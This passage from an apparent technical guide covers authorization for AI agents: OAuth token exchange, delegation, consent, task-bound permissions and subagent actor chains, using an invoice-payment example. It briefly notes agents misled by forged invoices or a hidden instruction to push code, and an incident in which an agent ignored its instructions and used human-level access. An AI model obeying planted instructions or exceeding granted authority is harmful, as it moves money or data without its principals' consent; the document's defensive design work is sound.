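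Hardware evidence has the same limit. A payment system could demand proof that a caller is running approved software in a protected processor. Copies running elsewhere would fail that test, but they would still exist and could look for a service with a weaker one. A copy could also avoid agent identity checks entirely by logging in through an ordinary web page with Alice's stolen password, and the service would record the visitor as Alice.

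## Giving an instance a user's authority

`inv-017` now has a name and a key, but neither entitles it to pay anyone. Alice has the right to approve payments, and the company has to decide how her instance comes to use that right. The instance can use a token that names only Alice, act for Alice under its own name, or use its own account with no user involved.

### Whose name goes on the request

Engineers call it *impersonation* when an instance's token names only Alice. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines impersonation to mean that, within the rights the token covers, nobody who receives it can distinguish the instance from Alice. The token need not carry all of Alice's rights, since an authorization server can limit it to one service, a few minutes or even a single use. The main advantage is that nothing else has to change, because the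 payment system already has Alice and her daily limit on record. An agent that works through Alice's logged-in browser impersonates her without any setup. But if the log shows two payments to one supplier, nobody can tell from it whether Alice or her instance made the second, and the payment system can't block the instance without also blocking Alice.

With *delegation*, the instance keeps its own identity and the token names both the instance and the user. The payment system can then apply Alice's rights together with a stricter rule for agents. For example, Alice may be allowed to change a supplier's bank details while an agent acting for her is not. Delegation needs an authorization server that issues such tokens, a platform that can identify its instances and a payment system that reads the field naming the instance. Companies can easily overlook the last requirement. Most of these tokens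 are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed and made up of named fields, and software that reads them normally ignores fields it doesn't recognise. An old payment system would therefore accept the token and treat the request as Alice's own, so the company would be back to impersonation without any error message.

An agent can also act on its own behalf. In OAuth's client credentials grant, the agent authenticates itself and receives a token that isn't tied to a user. McGuinness's instance profile then puts the instance in the field that normally holds the user's name. This suits work that no particular person asked for, such as filing the day's invoices overnight, and the work continues when Alice leaves the company. But somebody has to decide what the agent may do, and using one account for both Alice and Bob would bring back the confused deputy problem.

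A single agent can combine these methods. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) describes an agent on Google's cloud and decides for each tool server whether the agent calls it as the employee or as itself. The agent uses an on-behalf-of token for one query and its own identity for the data warehouse. A backend program sends e-mail after someone approves it.

An agent working unattended may still need a user's authority rather than its own account. Alice may want a payment run at two in the morning to use her authority and count against her limit. Jones and colleagues allow for this. An authorization server normally issues no refresh token in an exchange, but it can do so when the client needs access after the user has left. The instance may then make a payment days after Alice agreed to it, when she may have moved to another department. A reasonable test for choosing between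 the agent's account and a delegated token is whose right the action uses. Filing invoices is the company's business, so it fits the agent's own account. A payment under Alice's limit fits a delegated token, provided the authorization server checks at every refresh that she still has the right to pay.

### One exchange, from Alice to her instance

Token exchange swaps one token for another. For a single step of delegation it goes like this:

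1. Alice logs in, and the invoice platform receives a token that names her. This is the *subject token*.
2. The platform starts `inv-017` and gives it the signed assertion with its identifier, which serves as the *actor token*.
3. The software around the model sends both to the authorization server, with the name of the target service and the rights it wants there.
4. The authorization server authenticates the client, checks both tokens and decides whether this actor may act for this user.
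5. It returns a new token for the payment system.

The `may_act` field in the subject token can help with the fourth step. It names a party who is allowed to become the actor. Alice's subject token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "may_act": { "sub": "invoice-platform" }
}
```

Copying makes the `may_act` field less useful. When Alice logs in at 8:50, `inv-017` doesn't exist yet, so the field can name the platform but not, in practice, the instance. Under RFC 8693, the server can still check that the client making the request matches `may_act`, but all 40 instances pass that check, including Bob's. The only safeguard against Bob's instance exchanging Alice's subject token is the platform keeping that token away from it.

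The new token, which lets Alice's instance act for Alice, would contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "client_id": "invoice-platform",
  "scope": "payments.submit",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://attester.company.example",
    "sub": "https://attester.company.example/instances/inv-017"
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<fingerprint of inv-017's public key>" },
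  "exp": 1796375100
}
```

| Field | What the payment system can establish from it |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The company's authorization server issued the token, which its signature confirms |
| `aud` (audience) | The token is for the payment system and not for some other service |
| `sub` (subject) | The authority is Alice's, so her daily limit applies |
| `client_id` | The invoice platform requested the token |
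| `scope` | The holder may submit payments but not, say, edit supplier records |
| `act` (actor) | `inv-017` is acting, so rules for agents apply and the log can name it |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | The request must carry a signature made with this key |
| `exp` (expiry) | The token stops working at 09:05 UTC on 4 December 2026, counted in seconds since 1970 |

The token establishes that `inv-017` may submit payments for Alice, but no field shows whether she wanted this particular invoice paid. Limiting that authority to a specific task requires additional mechanisms. The fields inside `act` only identify the actor, so an expiry time placed there would have no effect. If `inv-017` later passes the work on, the new token can record it as an earlier actor, nested inside the `act` entry for the current one.

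The token covers one right at one service because of how OAuth combines requests. Jones and colleagues explain that a client asking for several rights at several services in one request is asking for every right at every service. If the instance requested "read" and "write" for both the invoice archive and the payment system, it would also be asking to write to the archive, which nobody intended, so it makes a separate exchange for each service.

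An auditor should check the tokens the server issues, because the request alone can be misleading. Without an actor token, the exchange can produce only impersonation. Even with one, under RFC 8693 the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Alice logs out or an administrator cancels her original token, the payment token keeps working until 9:05 unless the company has built a way to cancel it. RFC 8693 also permits servers to skip client authentication, but warns that anyone who steals a token can then exchange it for others.

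Designers disagree about which token field should name the agent. In AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues put the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. In the token above, `client_id` names the platform, so a payment system built for AIMS would treat the whole platform as the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications provide the `act` field but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Until one exists, two companies can misread each other's logs even if both follow published documents.

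A token that names both the user and the agent reveals both identities to any service that reads it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and allows for a job interview her employer doesn't know about. Services that can link the agent's requests to each other and to her could infer both the condition and the interview. Flanagan points out that a service can often verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and RFC 8693 allows a pseudonym in place of the user's name. A payment system needs to identify the user, but a service that only lists a supplier's prices probably doesn't.

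### What the user agrees to

RFC 8693 doesn't specify how the platform first gets Alice's token, or whether she knows that an agent will use it. *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes adding two parameters to the ordinary OAuth grant to close this gap.

The client sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with `requested_actor`, the identifier of the agent that would act for her. A consent screen normally names the invoice platform and the rights it is requesting, and Senarath and Dissanayaka recommend that it also show the agent's identity. If Alice agrees, the server issues a one-time code tied to her, the client and that agent. To exchange the code for an access token, the client must also send an `actor_token` that authenticates the agent, and the server rejects the request unless that token belongs to the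 agent Alice approved. The access token names the agent in its `act` claim. The process can begin when a service rejects a request for lack of rights, so Alice doesn't have to approve everything at the start.

The matching check is the best part of the design because a code Alice approved for the payer agent won't work for the reader agent. With ordinary consent, she approves the platform, and the platform decides which of its agents uses the grant. The consent screen is a weaker protection because the draft allows servers to display one but doesn't require it.

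The draft requires `requested_actor` to identify the actor uniquely, but doesn't settle whether the actor is a single instance or a configured agent. The example token uses `actor-finance-v1`, which looks like the name of a configured agent. If the actor is a single instance, Alice sees "inv-017" on the consent screen, which means nothing to her, and she must consent again for every new session. If it is a configured agent, she can make sense of the name, but any of its instances can pass the check.

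Senarath and Dissanayaka last revised the draft on 25 August 2025. It never became a working group document, and the IETF's status page lists it as expired and archived since February 2026. Part of the idea survived in McGuinness's client instance draft, which also let clients present an actor token outside token exchange.

### How far existing OAuth reaches

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on it. These standards already authenticate the user and issue signed tokens that expire. South, Marro and colleagues add a token that describes the agent and another that records the delegation and its limits, and refers to both the user and the agent. They also propose translating instructions in ordinary language into structured permissions that a person can inspect. OAuth only enforces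 the scope it receives, so a person or another system must work out which scope an instruction like "deal with the supplier invoices" implies.

In the October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South argues that existing standards work well when an organisation's agents use its own tools while the user is present. They become inadequate when agents work after the user has left, cross into other organisations or pass work to further agents, and when people face more requests than they can judge. South also wants agents to use explicit delegation instead of impersonating users. By this account, existing standards are enough for Alice's instance to pay an invoice through the company's own system at 9:02, while she is at work, but not for it to instruct an outside bank at two in the morning, because she is away and the instruction goes to another organisation.

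The OAuth working group has many proposals for filling those gaps. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher argued that agents need something more capable than `sub` and `act.sub`. Bjorn Hjelm objected that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem, or even on what "agent" and "instance" mean. Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, doubted that OAuth has the right foundation for agents and offered a new protocol called AAuth, which had three deployments in June. Kasselman distinguished pragmatic fixes to existing deployments from replacements that could take nearly a decade. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which recounts how the AIMS draft came together, favours combining existing standards over inventing new ones.

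The number of drafts kept growing. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reported in August that, by one count, there were more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group alone. The IETF's list of July 2026 sessions includes presentations on gaps in agent authorization and on how to cluster the group's work. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) recounts that in September the group began a series of extra online meetings to examine whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold. Flanagan cautions that discussion in the group doesn't make a proposal a standard.

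In November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at the IETF meeting in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, they discussed whether an OAuth client identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running instance of it, a distinction standards writers have not always made. This matters for delegation. If the software has 40 sessions running, a rule that "this client may act for Alice" covers all 40 if the identifier stands for the software, but only one if it stands for an instance. On 3 December, Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the OAuth group whether to take on a draft that lets servers announce that they require DPoP. The draft would help against stolen tokens but would not change delegation.

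Meanwhile, vendors are building on the existing standard. *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents* (Cyber Jack, 2026) reports that version 1.70 of FusionAuth, an identity product, added token exchange for agents that act on customers' behalf. A company that needs delegation this year would do well to use token exchange too and keep the agent-specific fields easy to change.

### Consent when forty instances ask

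If the invoice platform asked for consent for every instance, Alice would see 120 consent screens a day, because she handles 30 invoices and each starts a session with three subagents. She would soon stop reading them. Security engineers call this *approval fatigue*, and attackers exploit it. In September 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password kept triggering login requests on the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one.

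Alice could instead consent once to the payer as a configured agent, based on a clear description of what it may do for her. The authorization server would then issue a separate short-lived token to each instance and ask her again only when an instance requested something beyond that consent. She would not have agreed to `inv-041` specifically, which she has no way to judge, but to having software of this kind submit payments for her, which she can. Her consent should lapse if the platform gives the payer new tools or a substantially different job. The platform would have to report such changes, because the authorization server cannot otherwise detect them.

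For the exceptions, Alice may be away from the screen where the agent is working. Kasselman and colleagues recommend Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard for asking a user through a separate channel:

1. The platform sends the authorization server a request that identifies Alice and the access it wants.
2. The server returns a reference for the request and sends a notification to Alice's phone.
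3. Alice approves or refuses in an authenticator app.
4. If she approves, the platform uses the reference to collect an access token.

A request can wait until Alice is out of a meeting, but CIBA also makes it easy to interrupt her, and 40 instances can do so at once. If `inv-017` and its 9:02 copy both decide to pay the disputed invoice, her phone shows two nearly identical requests. She could easily assume that her first tap didn't register and approve both. Showing her the invoice number would help much more than showing the instance's identifier, but the payment system should in any case refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

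CIBA lets the client attach a short message to the notification, so the text Alice sees may come from an agent that a forged invoice has just misled. A message like "Routine payment, invoice 318" could conceal a new bank account. The authorization server should instead compose the message from the amount, payee and account number in the request, and issue a token valid only for those details. The platform could also bundle a dozen small payments into one request to interrupt Alice less often, though she will look less closely at each payment.

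South's white paper treats consent to each action as unscalable and favors rules set in advance and checks that depend on the action's risk. This seems right for most of the 120 screens. Whoever writes the rules then faces the difficult decisions, but can at least think about them without interruption.

Many agents already ask for confirmation in their own window, with prompts such as "Pay invoice 318? Yes / No". AIMS (Kasselman et al.) does not accept such a click as authorization. It requires the agent to tie the click to a verifiable grant from the authorization server, for example by starting a CIBA request. The payment system cannot see the window, so it would have to trust the platform's report that Alice clicked, and a faulty or compromised agent could report a click that never happened. Under this rule, Alice may have to confirm one payment twice. For a harmless step, the click may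 be enough to make the agent wait for approval, provided the token already covers the action and nobody treats the click as evidence of new authority.

CIBA doesn't fully solve this either. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that only the client can start a CIBA request, and that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval emerges midway through a task. For example, the payment system may detect that a supplier changed its bank details yesterday and need Alice's confirmation before it releases the money, but it can't use CIBA to request that confirmation itself.

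### Crossing to another organisation

So far, one authorization server has issued every token, but the company's bank has its own authorization server, with its own users and rules. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that a typical deployment of the Model Context Protocol may involve several clients, tool servers and authorization servers, and that the relationships among them can span organisations.

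`inv-017` shouldn't send the bank its company token. The token's `aud` field names the company's payment system, so the bank should refuse it, and a careless or dishonest recipient could try to use it at the company. AIMS recommends identity and authorization chaining instead. The instance exchanges its current token at the company's authorization server for a *JWT authorization grant*, a signed statement identifying Alice and addressed to the bank's authorization server, and then presents the grant to the bank's server. That server checks the signature, matches Alice to one of its own users, applies its own rules about what she and her instance may do there, and issues a token for the bank's systems.

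A variant, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, starts from the proof of Alice's login. It suits a company whose many outside software services all trust the same identity provider, and Alice doesn't have to log in again at each one. An administrator typically decides which services may connect, so Alice may never see a consent screen. This is reasonable for access to company invoices, but much less so for access to her private bank account.

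Both methods require the bank to decide beforehand to accept statements from the company's authorization server, usually under a contract. The bank relies on the company's claim that `inv-017` is working for Alice, and may not need to know much about the instance itself. Kasselman and colleagues require that an exchange across organisations disclose only what the other side needs for its decision. The company could send a reference that means nothing to the bank but that the company can use to find `inv-017` in its own records. If the bank questions a payment, it can quote the reference without learning how the company organises its agents.

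## Deciding what an instance may do

Alice's instance can now prove that it acts for her. The company still has to decide which of her rights to give the instance, because Alice can do far more in the payment system than any single invoice requires.

### One role for every task

Companies usually decide what employees may do by giving them roles, such as "accounts clerk", that each come with a list of permissions. This is called *role-based access control* (RBAC). When a clerk moves to sales, the administrator changes one assignment, and an auditor can check fifty clerks by reading the role's one list of permissions. The method works because somebody knows a clerk's duties in advance and those duties change slowly.

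RBAC also suits some agents. Alice's reader needs only a role with one right, to read the invoice archive. RBAC works less well for an agent that accepts whatever task a user types. Suppose the staff give the invoice agent 20 kinds of task, from finding an old invoice to paying a new one. Each needs two or three rights, but together they need 15, so a single "invoice agent" role must contain all 15. An instance looking for an old invoice can then also pay suppliers and edit their bank details. The role keeps growing, because each new kind of task adds rights and nobody dares to remove one without knowing which task will fail.

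Smaller roles help only if the administrator can predict which combination of rights the agent will need. Fifteen rights can be combined in 32,768 ways, and the agent chooses its steps after it starts. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that RBAC also cannot express conditions such as the time or the device. Delegation does set an outer limit, because the payment system also checks Alice's own rights, but those rights let her pay any supplier.

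Auth0, which sells identity software, discusses an incident in which an agent had the same access as a human operator and ignored the natural-language instructions that were its only restraint. Auth0 blames identity systems that model only human users and predictable services.

### Properties that the platform asserts

An administrator can instead write rules about an agent's attributes, such as the properties that the platform asserts in Carleton's draft. The draft's example is a support agent in the group `support-eng` that has the role `responder` and works in one chat channel. At the invoice company, the payment system's table for translating such properties might contain:

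| Property from the platform | Permission in the payment system |
|---|---|
| Group `accounts-payable` | Read invoices and orders |
| Group `accounts-payable`, context `ledger:berlin` | Submit payments from the Berlin ledger |
| Role `supplier-desk` | Edit suppliers' addresses, but not their bank details |

An agent created for the Berlin ledger at ten o'clock can start making payments a minute later without anyone writing a role for it. But anyone who can add an agent to a group on the platform now controls rights in the payment system. Carleton rules out basing permissions on display names, which can change.

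These rules are based on the agent and its surroundings, not its task, so the Berlin payment agent has the same rights whether someone asked it to pay one invoice or thirty.

### Requests with a payee and an amount

An ordinary OAuth scope such as `payments.submit` can't express "pay Keller Paper 1,200 euros". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, let the client send a structured description in a field called `authorization_details`. For Alice's payer it might contain:

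```
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["submit"],
  "locations": ["https://payments.company.example"],
  "invoice": "2291",
  "payee": "Keller Paper",
  "payee_account": "<account in the supplier records>",
  "max_total": "1200.00 EUR",
  "not_after": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z"
}
```

The standard requires only `type`, which determines what else the description may contain. It also defines a few optional common fields, including `actions` and `locations`, and the company would define the rest. The authorization server uses the details to ask for consent. It must refuse a request with an unknown field, so a limit with a misspelt name causes an error instead of being ignored. Values within one description combine in every possible way, as they do in a token exchange, so a client that wants to read only the contacts and write only the photos can send two descriptions.

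An authorization server often has to judge whether a new request exceeds what the user approved. Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no general way to compare two requests, because the fields mean different things at different services. For example, "write" may include "read" at one service but not at another. The standard also gives a client no way to look up which fields a service expects. Clients depend on private agreements for this, according to Zehavi (2026) in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. Zehavi proposes descriptions that clients can look up and error messages that identify what is missing. These would help an agent that meets new services every week more than they would help a bank's long-standing partner.

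A detailed request can still be wrong if the payer fills in the fields from a forged invoice, so the company should take the account number from its own supplier records.

### From a task to a set of permissions

Somebody also has to get from Alice's words to those fields. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, calls an approved task a *Mission* and creates it in steps:

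1. The client submits a structured description of the task, with a goal, the services it needs, an expiry time and any limits.
2. The authorization server derives concrete permissions from it, in the format that Lodderstedt and colleagues defined.
3. A person approves the permissions. The server records them along with the task and computes a digital fingerprint of each.
4. Every access token for the task carries some or all of these permissions and a reference to the Mission.
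5. When the Mission expires or someone revokes it, the server stops issuing and renewing tokens.

In the draft's example, the goal is to reconcile the third quarter's invoices and post adjustments under 500 dollars. The server derives a permission to read invoices issued from July to September and another to write journal entries of up to 500 dollars.

McGuinness's draft does not cover the first translation, from ordinary language into the structured description. A "Mission Shaper" might do it, which in practice would probably be a language model. If Alice types "settle up with Keller Paper, nothing big", the shaper has to turn "nothing big" into a number. If it sets the limit at 5,000 euros, every later step will enforce that limit.

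In the second translation, the authorization server turns the description into permissions under its own policy. It can narrow a concrete proposal from the client, in which case the same proposal and policy version must always give the same result. It can also generate permissions from free text, perhaps with a model, but then it can't guarantee the same result each time. McGuinness recommends narrowing a proposal where several vendors have to agree.

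The approval screen is the main chance to catch a mistake in either translation, so it must show the derived permissions as well as the goal. The fingerprints reveal later tampering with the record, but McGuinness acknowledges that they don't prove the person understood the screen or that the server displayed the permissions faithfully.

Even a correct translation can leave gaps. The draft limits the amount of each action but not the total, so an agent with the 500-dollar limit could post a hundred entries of 499 dollars, or 49,900 dollars in all. An experimental companion draft adds running totals. A service that supports only scopes also won't enforce the per-action limit, but one that implements the draft must refuse a request if it can't enforce a limit in the token.

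For open-ended work such as reconciling a customer's ledger, nobody can list the invoices in advance. McGuinness suggests setting limits, such as a customer, a maximum amount and a time window, that apply to whatever the agent finds. If the agent needs to go beyond those limits, a person has to approve a new Mission.

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Mission*, describes a similar scheme for AAuth. The agent proposes a task, a "Mission Authority" approves it and adds detail, and every later authorization depends on that context. In the OAuth version, the authorization server checks the Mission only when it issues or renews a token. *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* describes an optional layer that also decides whether the agent may go ahead at the moment of a consequential action. A company that lets agents move money would want that layer, since much can change between approval and payment.

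### Permissions depend on the plan

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a November survey of recent research that reports no experiments of its own, argues that a task doesn't have one fixed set of permissions. In its example, an assistant preparing a report can either process approved records locally or fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If both reports would be good enough, the second plan needs permissions for the outside service but the task doesn't. A tool that trims permissions to fit that plan will leave them in place.

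Zhou and Zhang propose that before an agent asks for more permissions, it should look for a plan π whose required permissions *A*(π) fall within the grant *G* that the user has already given, or *A*(π) ⊆ *G*. Among existing systems, MiniScope selects permissions for a plan that the agent has already proposed, while Prudentia uses policies and data labels to guide the planning. Since an agent often has to explore before it can plan, Zhou and Zhang suggest that users first approve limited exploration.

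They also separate evidence from authority. The payer can use a trusted supplier directory to find Keller Paper's account, because Alice has already authorized a payment to Keller Paper. If an invoice names a different company as the payee, paying that company would require new authority, which an invoice can't give.

A correct limit can also be lost before it reaches the service. In one example, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to a particular person, and the policy records both restrictions. The system then issues a credential that grants a general right to send mail, so the mail service checks the credential correctly and still delivers anything to anyone. An auditor who reads only the policy would miss this, so she should also take a credential from a test task and try to use it to exceed the policy's limits.

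### An overlay on existing permissions

Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, store permissions in a graph of relationships, such as "Alice is a viewer of this folder", instead of in the token, and query the graph at every request. An agent may view the folder if a chain of delegations connects the agent to a person who may view it and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. Delegations can carry conditions such as an expiry time. The rules for agents are added on top of the company's existing policy and don't change people's permissions.

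Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated conditions, every access the overlay gives an agent traces back to a person who has that permission. They measured the overlay's speed on synthetic models of Google Drive and Slack, with 1,000 operations per run. In the largest Drive model, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took about 6.8 milliseconds with the overlay and 5.3 without it. The mean more than doubled, so some checks were much slower. Adding a delegation and a session took a median of 9.4 milliseconds. These delays would hardly slow an agent that takes several seconds between steps. The tests don't measure safety, which depends on the proofs and on every action passing through the check.

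The proof is about agents, which causes a problem when many instances share an agent's name. Suppose the company registers the payer once, and both Alice and Bob delegate to it. The overlay checks whether any authorized person has delegated to the payer and whether the payer has any session in the right place, so Alice's delegation also satisfies the first condition for Bob's session. To prevent this, the company would have to register each instance as a separate agent.

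### Resources the agent acquires

An instance can also end up with rights that nobody chose to give it. Suppose the invoice agent may spend 20 dollars on a small cloud machine to process a backlog of scans. It orders a machine within those limits, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that permission to buy a resource should not count as permission to use it.

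In their design, a broker handles the purchase and quarantines whatever arrives. Another component checks the provider's records to see what the resource can do. The broker activates it only if those abilities, combined with everything the agent already holds, fit the task's limits. The agent receives a reference to the resource, never the raw credential. If evidence is missing, the broker refuses.

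A spending limit also would not stop an agent from opening four free accounts under different names where the policy allows one, or from getting a refund for a credential that still works.

Zhu and Wang tested 60 cases with five kinds of resource, including cloud machines, credentials and new agents. The system accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separately written checker also rejected all 89 records in a tampering test. In 18 more cases, they connected MCP client software to local containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized attempt to start a container.

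For comparison, six simple checks, such as one that looked only at the price, accepted all 60 of the original cases because Zhu and Wang built the cases to pass those checks. They wrote both the rules and the attacks, so the perfect scores are good evidence that the program follows its rules but weaker evidence that it would stop other attacks. The design also depends on every purchase and every later use going through the broker, which an agent with a company card and an open internet connection could bypass.

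### The payer with a role and with a task permission

At 9:00 Alice asks her instance to pay Keller Paper 1,200 euros for invoice 2291. With a standing role, her payer may pay anyone at any hour, within her limit of 5,000 euros a day. With the task permission from the earlier example, it may pay only Keller Paper's recorded account, up to 1,200 euros in total, until 9:30. Each row below is a separate attempt on a day with no other payments, except where it mentions one:

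| Attempted payment | Standing role | Task permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 euros to Keller Paper at 9:10, as Alice asked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1,200 euros to an unknown company | Allowed | Refused |
| 1,200 euros to "Keller Paper" at a new bank account | Allowed | Refused; allowed if the permission names only the supplier |
| 4,800 euros to Keller Paper | Allowed | Refused |
| A second 1,200 euros to Keller Paper at 9:12 | Allowed | Refused; allowed if the ceiling is per payment |
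| 1,200 euros to Keller Paper at two the next morning | Allowed | Refused |
| 1,200 euros to Keller Paper for paper that never arrived | Allowed | Allowed |

Someone who controls the payer could steal 5,000 euros a day under the role until the company noticed. Under the task permission, at worst a genuine supplier receives 1,200 euros too early or by mistake, and the company can probably recover the money.

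Two careless choices would undo most of this protection. If the permission names the supplier but not the account, the thief can collect 1,200 euros. If the ceiling also applies to each payment separately, the thief can collect that amount four times, or 4,800 euros in half an hour, before Alice's daily limit blocks a fifth payment. That is almost as much as the role would have allowed in a day. To enforce a total, the payment system has to track the spending, because a token doesn't record what its holder has already spent.

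The task permission also causes more interruptions. If the invoice turns out to include 40 euros for freight, the payer has to stop and ask. The company could allow a small margin and keep the payer's role as an outer limit in case someone approves a task permission that is far too broad.

### Whether the payment is what Alice meant

Neither the role nor the task permission stops the payment for paper that never arrived. The supplier, account, amount and time are all correct, but Alice would not have wanted the company to pay. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the web's new identity layer for agents will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. The same objection applies to permissions. McGuinness explicitly excludes intent from the Mission draft, which can establish that an action matches the approved permissions but not that it serves the task's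 purpose.

Some systems try to judge purpose directly. Task Shield, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks whether each step contributes to the user's task. This could catch a payment to a stranger, but it would probably miss that the paper hadn't been delivered, because the task was to pay Keller Paper. To catch that, the company needs a business rule, such as no payment without a delivery note, which Alice's checker could apply.

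The usual reply to the objection is that limits contain the damage even when nobody can verify intent. McGuinness describes a delegated agent's exposure as its permissions multiplied by the lifetime of its token. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a design document with a hidden instruction to push code to production. The instruction may influence the agent that reads the document, but that agent has only read access, so the system refuses the push.

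For payments, this reply is convincing. The company can't be sure that the payer has understood Alice, but it can limit the loss from a misunderstanding to 1,200 euros. The reply is weaker for information, because five minutes is long enough to copy a customer list, and revoking the token doesn't erase the copy. McGuinness concedes that if the Mission format lets an agent read secrets and write documents, it can't also forbid the agent to put the secrets in the documents.

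## Passing authority to subagents

To settle invoice 2291, `inv-017` starts a reader, a checker and a payer. Each needs some of the authority that Alice gave their parent, and none of them needs all of it. A subagent should therefore get at most those rights that its parent holds and its subtask also needs. If *P* is the set of the parent's rights and *N* the set that the subtask needs, the subagent's rights *C* must satisfy *C* ⊆ *P* ∩ *N*. Engineers call this narrowing *attenuation*. For Alice's invoice it works out like this:

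| Who | Rights |
|---|---|
| Alice | Read invoices and orders, edit supplier records, pay any supplier up to 5,000 euros a day |
| `inv-017` | Read invoice 2291 and its order, pay Keller Paper up to 1,200 euros until 9:30 |
| Reader | Read invoice 2291 |
| Checker | Read invoice 2291 and its order |
| Payer | Pay Keller Paper up to 1,200 euros until 9:30 |

Suppose the checker notices that Keller Paper has moved. Correcting the address requires the right to edit supplier records, which Alice has but `inv-017` doesn't, so the checker can't have it either. The parent has to ask Alice.

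An authorization server can enforce the limit set by *P* by comparing the new token with the parent's. Deciding what belongs in *N* requires judgment, usually by the parent's model. A forged invoice might cause that model to wrongly include the right to make payments. The reader would then get that right, but it would still cover only Keller Paper, 1,200 euros and the next half hour.

The rule requires the parent, `inv-017`, to hold the right to pay in order to pass it on, even though the parent never submits a payment itself and reads everything its subagents report. A company could issue a right that the parent can pass on but not use. This would help only a little, because the parent also writes the payer's instructions.

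### Earlier actors in the token

Under McGuinness's instance profile, a subagent that needs its own access token gets it by token exchange and presents its own signed evidence of identity. The server puts the subagent in the `act` field and nests the parent inside. If the payer is `inv-020`, the main part of its token would be:

```
{
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
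  "scope": "payments.submit",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://attester.company.example/instances/inv-020",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://attester.company.example/instances/inv-017"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost entry is the current actor, and the most deeply nested entry is the earliest. Anyone who reads the token can see that authority passed from Alice to `inv-017` and then to `inv-020`.

However, RFC 8693 states that the earlier actors in that history are "informational only" and that a service must not consider them in access decisions. Suppose the security team discovers at 9:04 that a forged invoice has misled `inv-017`. The payment system can refuse requests from `inv-017`, but if it follows the standard, it can't refuse the payer just because `inv-017` appears in the payer's history, so somebody has to cancel the payer's token separately.

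RFC 8693 has two more gaps. It suggests limiting the scope of delegated tokens but doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last, so a server can widen a subagent's rights and still comply. The standard also doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens in an exchange come from the same task. A compromised subagent could combine its own valid token with a user token from another task, and a server with a loose policy would sign a new token recording a delegation that never happened.

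### Three repairs from 2026

Under McGuinness's instance profile, the server keeps the parent's entry when it adds the subagent's. McGuinness points out that a compromised instance therefore can't remove its own entry by spawning a subagent. The server also must not add an entry for an instance that presented no evidence. These rules apply only to exchanges that servers process under the profile, so a subagent that simply uses its parent's token adds no entry.

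The chain records only delegation, so it also omits copying. If the platform copies `inv-017` to create `inv-041` and obtains a token for the copy directly from Alice's grant, the chain lists only `inv-041`. The copy may have inherited a deception from `inv-017` along with the rest of its context, but only the platform's own records connect the two.

In the separate actor profile, McGuinness gives the `act` field one structure across several kinds of token. The field identifies each actor by its name together with the authority in whose namespace that name has meaning. A service must treat two identifiers as different actors, however similar they look, unless it has a rule that maps one to the other. The profile leaves each deployment to decide who may act for whom. Two companion drafts add optional evidence about the chain. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026)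 adds a signed receipt for each actor that shows which issuer added that actor to the chain. In the other draft, which the IETF hosts, each actor signs its own participation and the target it authorized, and a chain of hashes links the signatures.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lets services use the history of actors in access decisions. Every token in a task carries the same workflow identifier, and the authorization server may append actors to the chain but never remove or reorder them. An actor joins the chain when it acts toward the next service, not when it receives a token. A company can choose the *declared* profiles, in which the authorization server vouches for the chain, or the *verified* profiles, in which each actor also signs a *step proof* that ties its participation to the workflow, the previously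 accepted history and the intended target.

The company also chooses whether the next service sees the whole chain, a selection of it, or only the current actor. In Prasad and colleagues' examples, an emergency change to critical infrastructure discloses the whole chain, a confidential merger review discloses a selection, and a bank's wire payments disclose only the current actor. A service that sees only the current actor can't base a decision on earlier actors.

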